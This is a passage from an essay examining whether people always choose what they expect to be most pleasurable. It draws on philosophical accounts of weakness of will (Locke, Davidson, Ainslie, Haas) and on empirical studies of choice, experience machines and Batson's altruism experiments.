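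Psychological hedonists don't need the swap, since their claim is already about pleasure, but they do need the diagnosis that anyone who chooses the less pleasant option has misjudged the amounts. This is an empirical claim, and there is reason to doubt it. People who have had many hangovers are often good at predicting the next one. If a man says as he orders a drink that it won't be worth tomorrow's headache, Socrates has to say that he doesn't really believe this. Holton, in *Akrasia*, summarises the version in Plato's *Meno* as the argument that bad things make people miserable, and nobody would do what they believe will make them miserable. This version is no better, because its second premise is what critics deny.

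### Locke's change of mind

John Locke at first held a view close to the maximising claim, but later abandoned it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, he held in the first edition of his *Essay* (1689) that the greater apparent good determines the will. By "good" Locke meant pleasure, or whatever produces it, so on this view people choose whatever looks likely to bring them the most pleasure.

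Locke's first account of willing came close to making psychological hedonism true by definition, because he equated willing a thing with being more pleased with it than with the alternative. He later saw that these are different. He points out in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that a man might prefer flying to walking, but nobody would say that he ever wills to fly.

On Locke's account, a sinner always chooses what looks best to him, so his only fault is misjudging what is best. When Locke asked his friend William Molyneux for comments in 1692, Molyneux complained that this makes all sins come from the understanding, and that it seems harsh to damn a man because he understands no better.

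From the second edition of his Essay Concerning Human Understanding (1694) onwards, Locke held that "uneasiness" determines the will, by which he meant any pain of the body or disquiet of the mind. He describes a drunkard who knows that drinking will ruin his health and use up his money. Unlike Socrates' drinker, this man hasn't measured anything wrongly, but he still goes to the tavern because he gets thirsty and feels uneasy at the thought of missing his drinking companions.

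One of Locke's arguments for the change was that if the greater apparent good determined the will, people would be constantly occupied with getting into heaven, since its joys are infinite. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of an infinite pleasure has a higher expected reward than any certain earthly pleasure. Yet many people who believe in heaven spend most of their time on other things. A hedonist can't explain this by saying that they give less weight to distant pleasures, because an infinite pleasure divided by any finite number is still infinite. A better reply is that their belief is not sincere, or that no pleasure is infinite.

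Locke also argued that an absent good can't move the will because it doesn't exist yet, whereas uneasiness already exists. This is a poor argument. Next week's holiday doesn't exist yet, but the thought of it exists now, and that thought could move someone to pack.

Locke's later view is still a kind of hedonism, but present discomfort, rather than total future pleasure, now determines the will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "determine" could mean either that people aim to remove uneasiness or only that uneasiness drives them. It leans towards the second, causal reading because Locke constantly writes of uneasiness as pushing, driving and spurring. It also reads him as holding that uneasiness brings with it a desire to be rid of it. Without that desire, the drunkard might simply want beer and company, and his discomfort would explain why he wants them without being what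 he is trying to escape.

Locke held that the most pressing uneasiness "ordinarily" determines the will, but he added an exception, that people can usually suspend a desire while they examine whether acting on it would make them happy. This was part of his answer to Molyneux, since a man who could have stopped to think, and didn't, is to blame for the result. It also means that the strongest discomfort doesn't always determine the will. A hedonist could say that people stop to think only when some other discomfort, such as worry, makes them do so, but he would need evidence of that discomfort.

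### Davidson's three principles

The modern debate mostly starts from a paper that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1970. In Davidson's definition of akrasia, the agent judges the other option better "all things considered", and the solution he offers depends on that phrase. Davidson starts from three principles that all seem true:

- **P1.** If an agent wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes he is free to do either, then he will intentionally do *a* if he intentionally does either of them.
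- **P2.** If an agent judges that *a* would be better than *b*, then he wants to do *a* more than *b*.
- **P3.** There are akratic actions.

P1 and P2 together imply that nobody intentionally does *b* while judging *a* to be better. P3 seems to imply that people do. Davidson admitted that nobody could prove P3, but he was certain of it.

He argues that P2 and P3 are about different kinds of judgement. When people deliberate, they make *conditional* judgements. For example, they might judge that going home is better in light of tomorrow's early start, and that staying is better in light of the good company. They can then judge that, in light of everything they have considered, going home is better. This judgement is still conditional on those reasons, so it isn't yet the *unconditional* judgement that going home is better. P2 applies only to unconditional judgements, while the akratic agent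 acts against a conditional one, so all three principles can be true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the akratic agent to the detective Hercule Poirot, who may think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without having concluded that Mustard did it. The akratic agent doesn't contradict himself, but he is irrational because he violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the available reasons.

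Most later philosophers think Davidson left out the most important cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend asks how he can think it would be best to drink, Sam answers that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam has reached his conclusion and doesn't seem to be waiting for more evidence, yet he is acting against it, which Davidson's principles don't allow.

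Another way out is to reject P2. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) recommends this and argues that Davidson's solution only rephrases the problem. Alfred Mele similarly holds that how strongly someone wants a thing may not match how good she thinks it is, for example because the thing is close at hand. Critics worry that this turns akrasia into compulsion, since it may be hard to see how a person acts freely if a desire moves her in spite of everything she thinks. But J. L. Austin wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". He described taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there was only one for each guest, without snatching them or wolfing them down.

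These principles are about what agents judge to be *better* and don't mention pleasure. The corresponding hedonistic principle is that if an agent expects *a* to be more rewarding than *b*, then he wants to do *a* more. Together with P1, this implies the maximising claim, at least for intentional actions. So anyone who accepts P1 and wants to reject the maximising claim has to find people who don't always want more what they expect to be more rewarding.

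Davidson gave an example that might be a knowing-choice case. A man is comfortable in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, everything considered, it would be better to stay where he is, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. He acts akratically without being tempted, and the example is a knowing-choice case if he also expects staying in bed to be more pleasant, even after allowing for any nagging guilt.

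A hedonist could try to use Davidson's solution. Perhaps the man's evidence suggests that he would enjoy staying in bed more, but he hasn't concluded that he would. This might be true of some people, but it doesn't explain a man who, like Sam, has already reached a conclusion.

### Which cases count against which version

The four cases below affect two versions of the maximising claim differently. On the *total* version, people always take the option they expect to bring the most pleasure over their whole future. On the *present* version, they always take the option they expect to be most pleasant now, say over the next half hour.

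| Case | What the agent expects | Total version | Present version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smoker who thinks she ought to quit | Smoking will be more enjoyable, both now and overall | Unharmed | Unharmed |
| A drinker who orders another round | The evening will be fun, but the hangover will outweigh it | False of him | Unharmed |
| A woman who goes on scrolling through her phone | A book would be more pleasant now, and no worse later | False of her | False of her |
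| A soldier who throws himself on a grenade | Staying back would be more pleasant, both now and overall | False of him | False of him |

The smoker may be akratic, because she may think she owes it to her children to quit. But she doesn't expect to enjoy quitting, so her case has no bearing on the hedonist claim. The drinker refutes the total version if his forecast is sincere. The present version explains why he drinks, which may be why it appeals to people.

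The soldier counts against both versions only if he has the expectations in the table, and a hedonist can reply that the soldier expects unbearable guilt. This reply is much less plausible for the woman with the phone. Reading a novel instead wouldn't harm anyone, and she isn't scrolling out of duty. If anything, she feels slightly guilty about scrolling.

A hedonist could also reply that she may not be thinking about the book at all, in which case she isn't comparing it with anything. Or she may expect the book to be more pleasant once she has started, but dread the effort of getting up to fetch it. Suppose she expects reading to give her 6 units of pleasure a minute and scrolling 4. Over half an hour that is 180 against 120, so the unpleasantness of fetching the book would have to exceed 60 units, the pleasure of 15 minutes of scrolling, to make scrolling the better option. If a friend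 put the open book in her lap and asked which she would enjoy more, and she said the book but went on scrolling, neither reply would work.

R. M. Hare, who denied that akrasia is possible, argued that people in apparent cases either can't do otherwise or say "I ought to" when they mean only that most people would think so. A hedonist can adapt both explanations. The woman might be unable to put the phone down, or she might call reading more enjoyable because educated people are supposed to say that. Each explanation is surely true of some people, but it would be surprising if the two covered everyone who has kept scrolling after they stopped enjoying it.

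Addiction may provide harder cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Edmund Henden's observation that addicts may go on taking a drug even when they don't find it pleasurable. But they may take it to avoid the pain of withdrawal, which would fit hedonism. Experiments on wanting without liking test hedonism more directly, because the experimenters can measure wanting and liking separately.

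### Ainslie on rewards that grow as they approach

The psychologist George Ainslie's work suggests a way to defend the drinker's choice as a kind of maximising. Ainslie argues that people and other animals give less weight to a reward the longer they have to wait for it, and that the weight follows a *hyperbolic* curve. In a simple version, the present value *V* of a reward of size *A* after a delay of *D* days is

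*V* = *A* / (1 + *D*).

Suppose someone values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in days, and she can have a reward of 50 now or 100 in three days. The smaller reward is worth 50/1 = 50 to her and the larger is worth 100/4 = 25, so she takes the smaller one. Five days earlier, the smaller reward was worth 50/6 ≈ 8.3 and the larger was worth 100/9 ≈ 11.1, so she preferred the larger one and may have sincerely resolved to wait for it. Her preference switches once the smaller reward is less than two days away, because at two days the values are equal (50/3 = 100/6).

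*Exponential* discounting wouldn't produce this reversal. It reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for each day of waiting, so moving both rewards closer by the same number of days never changes which one she prefers. At 10 per cent a day, the larger reward would be worth 100 × 0.9³ ≈ 73 when the smaller was available immediately, so she would wait. Five days earlier, both values would be about 41 per cent lower, and she would still prefer the larger reward.

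*Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, a forum post that summarises Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, gives the example of an alcoholic who moves to a town where nobody sells alcohol, because he expects his preferences to change. Ainslie calls the relation between a person's successive selves "limited warfare". People also make rules for themselves, treating today's choice as a prediction of all the similar choices to come. If the alcoholic sees one drink tonight as a sign that he will drink every night, he stands to lose much more by taking it.

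Ainslie's account resembles Socrates' diagnosis, since both explain weakness of will by how near the pleasure is. But Socrates thought that nearness makes people misjudge a pleasure's size. On Ainslie's account, the woman may know that the rewards are 50 and 100 and still prefer the smaller one when it is close, so measuring the rewards more accurately wouldn't necessarily cure her weakness of will.

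A hedonist can therefore say that people always take the option with the highest *discounted* reward. This version is testable if he fixes the discount curve in advance. The formula above predicts that if the larger reward came six days after the smaller instead of three, she would change her mind five days ahead instead of two, because 50/6 = 100/12. If she changed her mind at some other time, the formula would be wrong about her. But a hedonist who adopts this version has given up the claim that people seek the most pleasure overall, and has conceded that the drinker knowingly chose less pleasure.

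Ainslie's reversals also differ from akrasia. Suppose that on Monday a man judges it best not to drink on Friday, but on Friday he judges it best to drink. His judgement has changed along with his preference, so he never does what he thinks is worse at the time. An akratic agent acts against the judgement he has *while he is acting*. Richard Holton has argued that what people ordinarily call weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily. Hyperbolic discounting explains that very well, but it doesn't explain Sam, who says with the glass in his hand that it would be best to abstain.

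To explain Sam's behaviour, a hedonist has to say that he values the same options in two ways at once. He gives tomorrow's headache its full weight in his judgement but discounts it in his desire. This is plausible, but it means that his considered view of what would be most rewarding isn't what motivates him.

Discounting can't explain the woman with the phone. Both the book and the phone are available immediately, so *D* is 0 for each and the formula leaves their values unchanged. If she expects the book to be worth 180 and scrolling 120, the formula predicts she will read.

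### Haas on competing systems

Julia Haas explains akrasia without assuming that a person has a single ranking of the options. Haas (2014), in *Weakness of Will*, argues that at least three systems in the brain control decisions, and that akrasia occurs when they interact badly. She takes them from research on reinforcement learning and neuroscience:

- The *Pavlovian* system produces hardwired responses, such as approaching food or freezing in fear.
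- The *goal-directed* system works out what each action would lead to and how good that would be.
- The *habit-based* system stores a value for each action in a familiar situation, based on how well the action has turned out before. It doesn't work out the consequences afresh.

In her later article *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*, Haas treats Davidson's tooth-brushing as a habit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the man's goal-directed system assigns a value of 6 to staying in bed and 2 to brushing his teeth. His habit-based system assigns 1 to staying in bed and 5 to brushing, because brushing before sleep has worked out well for years. If the habit-based system controls what he does, he gets up, although he has just worked out that he would be better off staying in bed. He doesn't feel compelled, because the value comes from a system of his own.

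Haas adds that such a habit should correct itself. If getting up turns out badly, its stored value falls, so the man should do it once or twice and then stop. So habit would be a less convincing explanation if he got up every night for ten years and regretted it every time.

Other cases involve the Pavlovian system. Haas cites an experiment in which people planning a sequence of choices tended to ignore whole branches that began with a large loss. The system cuts off these branches without comparing everything along them. In the same way, someone who can't face the first five minutes of a tax return might lose sight of the relief of having finished it. Haas also counts participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments as weak-willed. They believed they were giving another person painful electric shocks, and many who carried on sweated heavily and laughed at inappropriate moments. They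 seem to have acted against their own judgement, but it is less clear that they acted against their forecast of pleasure, because defying the experimenter might have felt even worse.

Davidson had also suggested dividing the mind. In a 1982 paper, he imagined two semi-independent departments, one that finds a course of action best and another that prompts a different one. But he thought each department had its own beliefs and reasons, whereas Haas's habit-based system needs only a stored value.

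A hedonist could use her account to argue that people always do what the system in control finds most rewarding, since each system favours the action to which it gives the highest value. But this differs from the maximising claim, which is about what the *agent* expects, and the man in bed expected to be better off staying there. The number that his habit-based system gives to brushing is a record of how brushing went in the past, and he needn't be aware of it. It also isn't obvious that the number measures pleasure.

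The rescued claim also needs a rule that determines which system will be in control. Without one, a hedonist can only infer which system was in control from what the person did, so he can explain any action. Haas calls the arbitration between the systems an "essential gray box", a part of the mechanism that still needs filling in. A rule that predicted which system would take control would make the claim testable, but the claim would then be a theory of how three systems compete, and the agent's expectation of pleasure would be only one of the things that determine what she does.

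Haas's account fits better with Garson's idea that pleasure may shape what people want without being what they aim at. Past rewards gave the man the habit that got him out of bed. But Haas describes the different kinds of weakness as psychologically indistinguishable, so the man couldn't tell by introspection which system had moved him.

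## Surveys of what people would choose and what they expect to enjoy

A hedonist can doubt that real people are like the imagined woman who goes on scrolling when she expects to enjoy a book more. Economists and psychologists have looked for real cases by asking people which of two options they would choose and which they think would make them happier. Anyone whose answers differ has reported a knowing-choice case, provided that by "happier" they mean something like "more pleasant".

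In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people what they would choose and what they expected would make them happier. Economists often use survey answers about happiness as a stand-in for utility, which assumes that people choose what they think will make them happiest. To test this assumption, the researchers asked for predictions and didn't measure how happy anyone later became. Predictions are also the right test of the claim that people always do what they expect to be most rewarding, because that claim allows for their expectations to be wrong.

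The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. The students considered ten of the 13 scenarios, each Denver patient considered at most six, and the telephone survey included only one because time was limited.

### Sleep or money

All three groups considered a choice between two almost identical jobs. One pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The other pays $140,000, but its unusual hours allow only about 6. These are the answers of the people who answered both questions, leaving out the 8 per cent of students who expected no difference in happiness:

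| Happier with | Would choose | Denver patients | National sample | Cornell students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Sleep | 58% | 74% | 29% |
| Money | Money | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| Sleep | Money | 12% | 7% | 23% |
| Money | Sleep | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Most people would choose the job they expect to make them happier. Almost everyone else expects to be happier in the job that allows more sleep but would choose the one that pays more.

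Careless answers can't easily explain this. Suppose everyone really ranks the jobs the same way on both questions, 70 in 100 favour sleep, and one person in ten slips when answering the question about choice. Then 7 people who favour sleep will say they would take the money, and 3 who favour money will say they would take the sleep. The ratio in Denver was 12 to 1. Random slips could produce a ratio that high only if at least 12 in 13 people really favoured sleep, but 29 per cent of the patients picked the money both times.

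### How often the answers differ

Across the whole study, choices and predictions agreed 83 per cent of the time. Agreement ranged from well below 50 per cent to above 95 per cent, depending on the scenario and the version of the questionnaire.

To check their method, the researchers included a choice between a free slice of apple and a free slice of orange, where little except enjoyment is at stake. Only 5 per cent of the students who expected a difference gave conflicting answers. The scenario at the other extreme was a choice between two summer internships, one that is extremely interesting but doesn't help the student's career and one that is probably boring but will help her get a job. In this scenario, 35 per cent expected to be happier with the interesting internship but would choose the boring one, and 3 per cent did the reverse.

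People sometimes give up happiness to do the nobler thing, as philosophers' examples might lead one to expect, but in at least one scenario more people gave it up by doing the less noble thing. In one scenario, which Benjamin and colleagues describe in full, a student has promised to attend a friend's birthday dinner and then wins front-row seats for her favourite musician on the same night. Fifteen per cent would keep the promise although they expected the concert to make them happier, and 7 per cent would go to the concert although they expected the dinner to make them happier. In another scenario, a driver on the way to a concert is the only witness when a truck hits a parked car and leaves. Among the Denver patients, 12 per cent would drive on although they expected to be happier if they stopped to call the police, and 7 per cent would stop although they expected to be happier if they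 drove on.

Choices differed from predicted happiness most consistently when money was involved. Seven scenarios offered more money in exchange for something else, such as sleep, time or living near friends, and in all seven people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting happiness. Among the Denver patients, 14 per cent thought they would be happier as a painter who becomes famous after death, but would choose a better-paid job in advertising. Only 2 per cent gave the opposite answers.

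The 83 per cent figure probably understates how many people would trade happiness for something else, because someone whose answers agree at one salary may give conflicting answers at another. The researchers gave some Denver patients a similar scenario about a painter three times, with different salaries. Among those who favoured the better-paid option more as its salary rose, 22 per cent gave conflicting answers for at least one salary, compared with an average of 12 per cent for any single salary.

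### What else people were choosing for

The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life, including their family's happiness, their health, their social status and their sense of purpose. Within a scenario, predictions of their own happiness accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their choices. The other 11 aspects together, without happiness, accounted for 21 per cent, and all 12 accounted for 41 per cent. Expected happiness was therefore by far the best single predictor, and the other aspects added little on average. They added more when the decision was important, as with the internships, where including them raised the share of variation explained from 24 to 37 per cent.

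The other aspects made a difference to people's choices even after taking predicted happiness into account, which should not happen if people cared only about their own happiness. With everything else held fixed, a one-point rise in predicted happiness on a seven-point scale went with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point scale for choice. The corresponding rises were 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

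A hedonist could attribute these smaller figures to measurement error. Suppose a student expects purposeful work to make her happy but reports her expected happiness inaccurately. Her answer about purpose then partly reflects expected happiness that her answer about happiness didn't capture, so purpose seems to matter in its own right when it doesn't.

To check this, the researchers had 230 students take the survey twice, weeks or months apart, and used the differences to estimate how noisy the answers were. They then added noise to the data, measured how the results changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the results without any noise. The figure for happiness rose to 0.59, but the figures for purpose (0.13), control and family happiness (both 0.11), and status (0.07) also rose slightly. The correction assumes that the noise is about the same size for everyone. It doesn't account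 for aspects of life that the researchers didn't measure, though they think these omissions most likely exaggerate the importance of happiness.

Another worry is that people who answer both questions may try to make their answers match, or may assume that the researchers want different ones. The researchers therefore asked some respondents only one question. Among people who answered both, the share choosing an option differed from the share expecting to be happier with it by 10.8 percentage points on average. The gap was 7.4 points when one group answered only the question about choice and another answered only the question about happiness. Asking both questions may therefore have created about a third of the 10.8-point gap.

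### Mistakes and other values

The psychologist Christopher Hsee had already found conflicts between choice and prediction in much smaller decisions. In a 1999 paper on value-seeking, he described two chocolates, a small one shaped like a heart and worth 50 cents, and a larger one shaped like a cockroach and worth $2. Of the participants, 68 per cent said they would choose the cockroach, but only 46 per cent predicted they would enjoy it more. If these figures describe similar people, at least 22 in 100 would choose the cockroach without expecting to enjoy it more.

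Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2003) found the same pattern more widely in *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision*. People were more likely to favour the option with the better economic value, specifications or function when choosing than when predicting their experience. The researchers suggest that decision-makers may be too "cold", contrary to the common view that people are ruled by impulse. *Why Don't We Choose What Makes Us Happy?* (2006), a blog post about this research, gives the example of two equally expensive audio systems. Most people chose the one with the higher wattage, although they expected to enjoy the richer-sounding one more.

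Hsee treats such choices as mistakes. He argues that people follow rules such as "get the most for your money" or "don't waste", even when they would enjoy another option more. *Suboptimal Choices and the Need for Experienced Individual Well-Being* (Hsee, Rottenstreich and Stutzer, 2012) also lists following salient rules as one of the ways people fail to choose well. Benjamin and colleagues suggest instead that people may be knowingly giving up some happiness for other things they care about. When they asked the students about any conflicts in their answers, only 7 per cent called them a mistake, though 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Many said they were weighing their own happiness against their family's, or short-lived happiness against a long-term goal.

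Choices alone can't settle the disagreement because, as the economist Kőszegi points out, any conclusion about people's well-being depends on an assumption beyond what they chose. Both readings are probably right about some cases. It's hard to believe that anyone gets a sense of purpose from a larger cockroach-shaped chocolate, but a student who takes a dull internship to have a career may be knowingly giving up enjoyment.

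Both readings count against the maximising claim. Hsee's participants chose the option they expected to enjoy less, so even if the choice was a mistake, they made it knowingly and not because they mispredicted their enjoyment. The readings differ in what they imply about motives. If someone buys the powerful stereo because she has learned that good specifications usually bring enjoyment, pleasure may still be her only ultimate aim, and she has applied a rule of thumb where it doesn't work. But if a student wants a career for its own sake, inferential hedonism is false of her.

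### How a hedonist can answer the surveys

The best reply is that a student who takes the boring internship may expect it to lead to a more enjoyable career, and may have been thinking only about the summer when she said the interesting one would make her happier. The researchers used several versions of the happiness question to see how choices relate to different measures of well-being. Some students predicted their happiness in life as a whole, and others their happiness in the few minutes after choosing. In each group, 22 per cent of answers conflicted with choices. If the students took the questions literally, neither the total nor the present version of the maximising claim fits them.

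But they may not have, and the researchers had no direct evidence of how people combined happiness at different times into one answer. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* reports on later work in which Benjamin and other colleagues asked people what they had in mind when answering questions about well-being. Some thought about the present, some about the coming years and some about their whole lives, and no wording reliably got everyone to consider the same period. Many also included their family or friends when the question was meant to be about themselves. This supports the hedonist's reply, although he would still have to show that the confusion shifts answers in the direction needed to explain the results.

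Happiness and life satisfaction may also differ from pleasure. Among the Denver patients, predictions of life satisfaction conflicted with choices 11 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for either of two questions about happiness. The closer match with life satisfaction is discouraging for hedonism, because life satisfaction is a judgement about how one's life is going, and a person can be satisfied with a life that contains a lot of unpleasant work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, eventually concluded that people want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, and that pursuing this is very different from maximising happiness.

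The choices in the main study were hypothetical, so people may not act as they said they would, and they may have wanted to look good. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010), in *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, an earlier version of the study, reply that social pressure would probably favour the option with less money, whereas the conflicting answers mostly favoured the one with more. Weakness of will doesn't explain the results either. The researchers asked many respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28 per cent of cases this differed from the option they thought they would choose. Leaving out those cases didn't change the main conclusions.

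In 2014 the same team studied an important real decision: how medical students in the United States rank the hospitals where they would like to train. A matching system uses these rankings to place them. The team surveyed students from 23 medical schools about their top four choices. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the rankings matched the students' predictions of happiness and life satisfaction about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. This was no better than in the hypothetical scenarios, though these students had four options instead of two. Some students instead favoured prestige, for example, or the place their spouse preferred.

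A hedonist would be repeating the circular defence by insisting that respondents must have expected their first choice to be the most rewarding, whatever they reported.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick posed a more extreme choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Benjamin and colleagues describe his "experience machine" as a device that would guarantee complete happiness for the rest of a person's life, without the person knowing that the experiences weren't real. Nozick expected most readers to refuse it. Readers who believe the guarantee and still refuse must care about something besides happiness.

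In a 2014 paper, *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, the philosopher Dan Weijers found that 84 per cent of his respondents wouldn't connect to the experience machine. But they might have disliked the thought of the equipment, doubted that it would work, or preferred the life they already had. A refusal is a knowing-choice case only if the person accepts that the machine would be more pleasant.

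Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the story to test whether people prefer the life they already have. He asked students to imagine being told that they had been living in an experience machine because of a mix-up. They could disconnect, or stay and have their memory of the conversation erased. When told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent said they would stay, compared with 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco and 87 per cent when told they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison.

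If Weijers's 84 per cent reflected only attachment to one's present life, about 16 per cent should have left De Brigard's machine when they knew nothing about the outside. If it reflected only a preference for reality, about 84 per cent should have left. In fact 54 per cent left, nearly halfway between the two predictions. Both motives seem to matter, although the comparison is rough because different people read different stories.

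De Brigard's results are weaker evidence against hedonism than they appear, because someone who leaves the machine for an unknown life, or for Monaco, may expect to enjoy it more. The prison version is the most informative, because the 13 per cent who chose a maximum-security prison presumably didn't expect to enjoy it more than the machine. They also couldn't have been trying to avoid a lifetime of regret, because staying would have erased their memory of the choice.

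Later surveys changed other features of the story. Weijers described a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and who had most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. Asked where the stranger should spend the rest of his life, 55 per cent of respondents chose the machine. Asking about a stranger removes respondents' attachment to their own lives, but their answers are then about what is good for somebody else, so they are weak evidence of what motivates the respondents themselves. In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study*, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences. While 29 per cent of respondents accepted the machine, 53 per cent accepted the pill. Some of the resistance to Nozick's offer therefore seems to come from the machine itself.

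### Good moods and unpleasant tasks

Maxime Taquet and colleagues (2016), in *Hedonism and the Choice of Everyday Activities*, used a smartphone app to record the moods and activities of more than 28,000 people over an average of 27 days. When people were in a bad mood, they were more likely to next do something that tends to improve mood, such as sport, and when they were in a good mood, something useful that tends to lower it, such as housework.

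If people always did whatever was most pleasant at the moment, it would be surprising for a good mood to lead them to do the washing-up. The hedonist would have to say that a good mood makes washing-up less unpleasant, or a dirty kitchen harder to bear. The claim that people maximise their total pleasure over time fits more easily, because a clean kitchen may bring more pleasure later, and a cheerful person can more easily tolerate an unpleasant half-hour. The researchers suggest that this pattern may help people give up short-term happiness for their long-term welfare.

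But they recorded how people felt without asking how they expected to feel after each option they had. A man who starts the washing-up in a good mood may be knowingly giving up pleasure, or he may expect to be annoyed all evening if he leaves it. Asking him beforehand how he would feel in each case would help to distinguish these explanations.

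## Laboratory experiments on human choice

In the surveys, people reported how they expected to feel, but most of the choices were imaginary. In laboratory experiments, participants can win real money and get real electric shocks, but experimenters rarely ask them beforehand how pleasant they expect each option to be.

### Taking another person's shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether people ever help someone for that person's sake. He concentrated on empathy, which he defined as feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone who is suffering. He distinguished it from personal distress, such as feeling alarmed or anxious. People who feel empathy are more likely to help, but hedonists can accept this because empathy may be unpleasant and helping may make it stop.

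If people help only to relieve their own distress at seeing someone suffer, they should help less when they have an easier way to relieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how Batson and his colleagues tested this in 1981. Each participant watched a recording, presented as live closed-circuit television, of another student, Elaine, who was working with the experimenters. She appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while doing a task, and after the second trial she said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them. An assistant then suggested that the participant might take Elaine's place.

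The experimenters told some participants that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, and told others that they could leave. People tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them, so to vary empathy, the experimenters gave participants a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly completed. Her answers were either very similar to the participant's own or very different.

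| Empathy | Leaving | Prediction if people want relief from their own distress | Prediction if empathy makes people want to help Elaine for her sake | Agreed to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Few help | Few help | 18% |
| Low | Difficult | Many help | Many help | 64% |
| High | Easy | Few help | Many help | 91% |
| High | Difficult | Many help | Many help | 82% |

The two theories make different predictions only about people who feel empathy and can easily leave. Ten of the 11 students in that group (91 per cent) offered to take the shocks, compared with two of the 11 low-empathy students who could also easily leave. If empathy had made no difference, the probability of finding ten or more of those 12 helpers in the high-empathy group would be about 1 in 1,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the groups were small.

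Batson's group got the same pattern with other ways of making it easy to leave and with another kind of need. In one experiment, however, they described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", and even people who felt a good deal of empathy behaved as the relief theory predicts. Batson can plausibly reply that their fear of pain outweighed a real desire to help, but then he could have explained either result.

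A better reply for the hedonist is that leaving the room ends people's distress only if they stop thinking about Elaine. Suppose that taking the shocks would cause a participant 10 units of displeasure, and watching the remaining trials would cause 12. If she feels little empathy, remembering Elaine afterwards might cause 1 unit. She leaves if she can (1 is less than 10), but takes the shocks if she would otherwise have to watch (12 + 1 is more than 10). If she feels a lot of empathy, the memory might cause 15 units, so she takes the shocks even when she is free to leave. Participants who only wanted to minimize their own displeasure could therefore produce the pattern Batson found.

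In 2009, Stocks and colleagues tested whether people help in order to escape the memory of the victim. They varied how easily participants thought they could put the victim out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected this to be easy. So the wish to escape the memory doesn't seem to explain much of the helping in situations like Batson's.

### Disapproval, guilt, sadness and joy

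People get benefits from helping besides relief, such as praise or a clear conscience. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, supporters of Batson's hypothesis don't deny this. They think these benefits are by-products, as Butler thought the pleasure of eating was.

Batson's group tested whether people help others because they fear disapproval. Participants read notes written by Janet, a lonely student who was looking for a friend. The experimenters asked some participants to imagine how she felt and others to read objectively, then invited them all to spend time with her. Some believed that Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused, while others replied in sealed envelopes and believed that nobody would know. In both cases, those who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than those who had read objectively.

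People can feel guilty about refusing to help even when nobody else knows they refused, so Batson's group tested guilt separately in 1988. They gave some participants an excuse for refusing, such as the information that most other people had refused too. The excuse reduced helping among people who felt little empathy, but had much less effect on those who felt a lot. This is evidence against the view that empathic people help to avoid guilt, but it isn't conclusive, because a person who learns that nobody else will help may feel guiltier about refusing.

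The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. The evidence for this is mixed. In 1987 his group gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it had temporarily frozen their mood, so that helping couldn't improve it. Empathic people then helped less, as Cialdini had predicted. Two years later, Batson's group told participants that something else would soon put them in a better mood. If Cialdini was right, this should have removed their reason to help, but empathic people helped just as much. Cialdini's result may have come from talk about the drug distracting people from the victim, though this explanation favors Batson's own view.

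People might help for the satisfaction of having helped, or for the joy of seeing the sufferer recover. If they want the satisfaction of having helped, they should be disappointed when someone else solves the problem first, but Batson's group found that empathic people were about as pleased when the problem went away without them. To test the second motive, the researchers offered participants news of a person in need and told them that the chance of an improvement was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Empathic people's interest in the news didn't rise steadily with the chance that it would be good.

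### Cialdini's rival account

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, concluded that empathy produces motivation whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person. Cialdini's group replied in 1997 that people who feel empathy stop distinguishing clearly between themselves and the sufferer, so they feel as if they are helping themselves and their help isn't altruistic.

To measure this "oneness", they showed participants seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and asked which pair best described their relationship with the person in need. They also asked to what extent participants would use the word "we" to describe that relationship. In three studies, oneness seemed to lead to helping, and empathy seemed to play no causal role. Batson's group pointed out problems with the method and ran two experiments that avoided them. In those experiments, empathy clearly mattered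 again.

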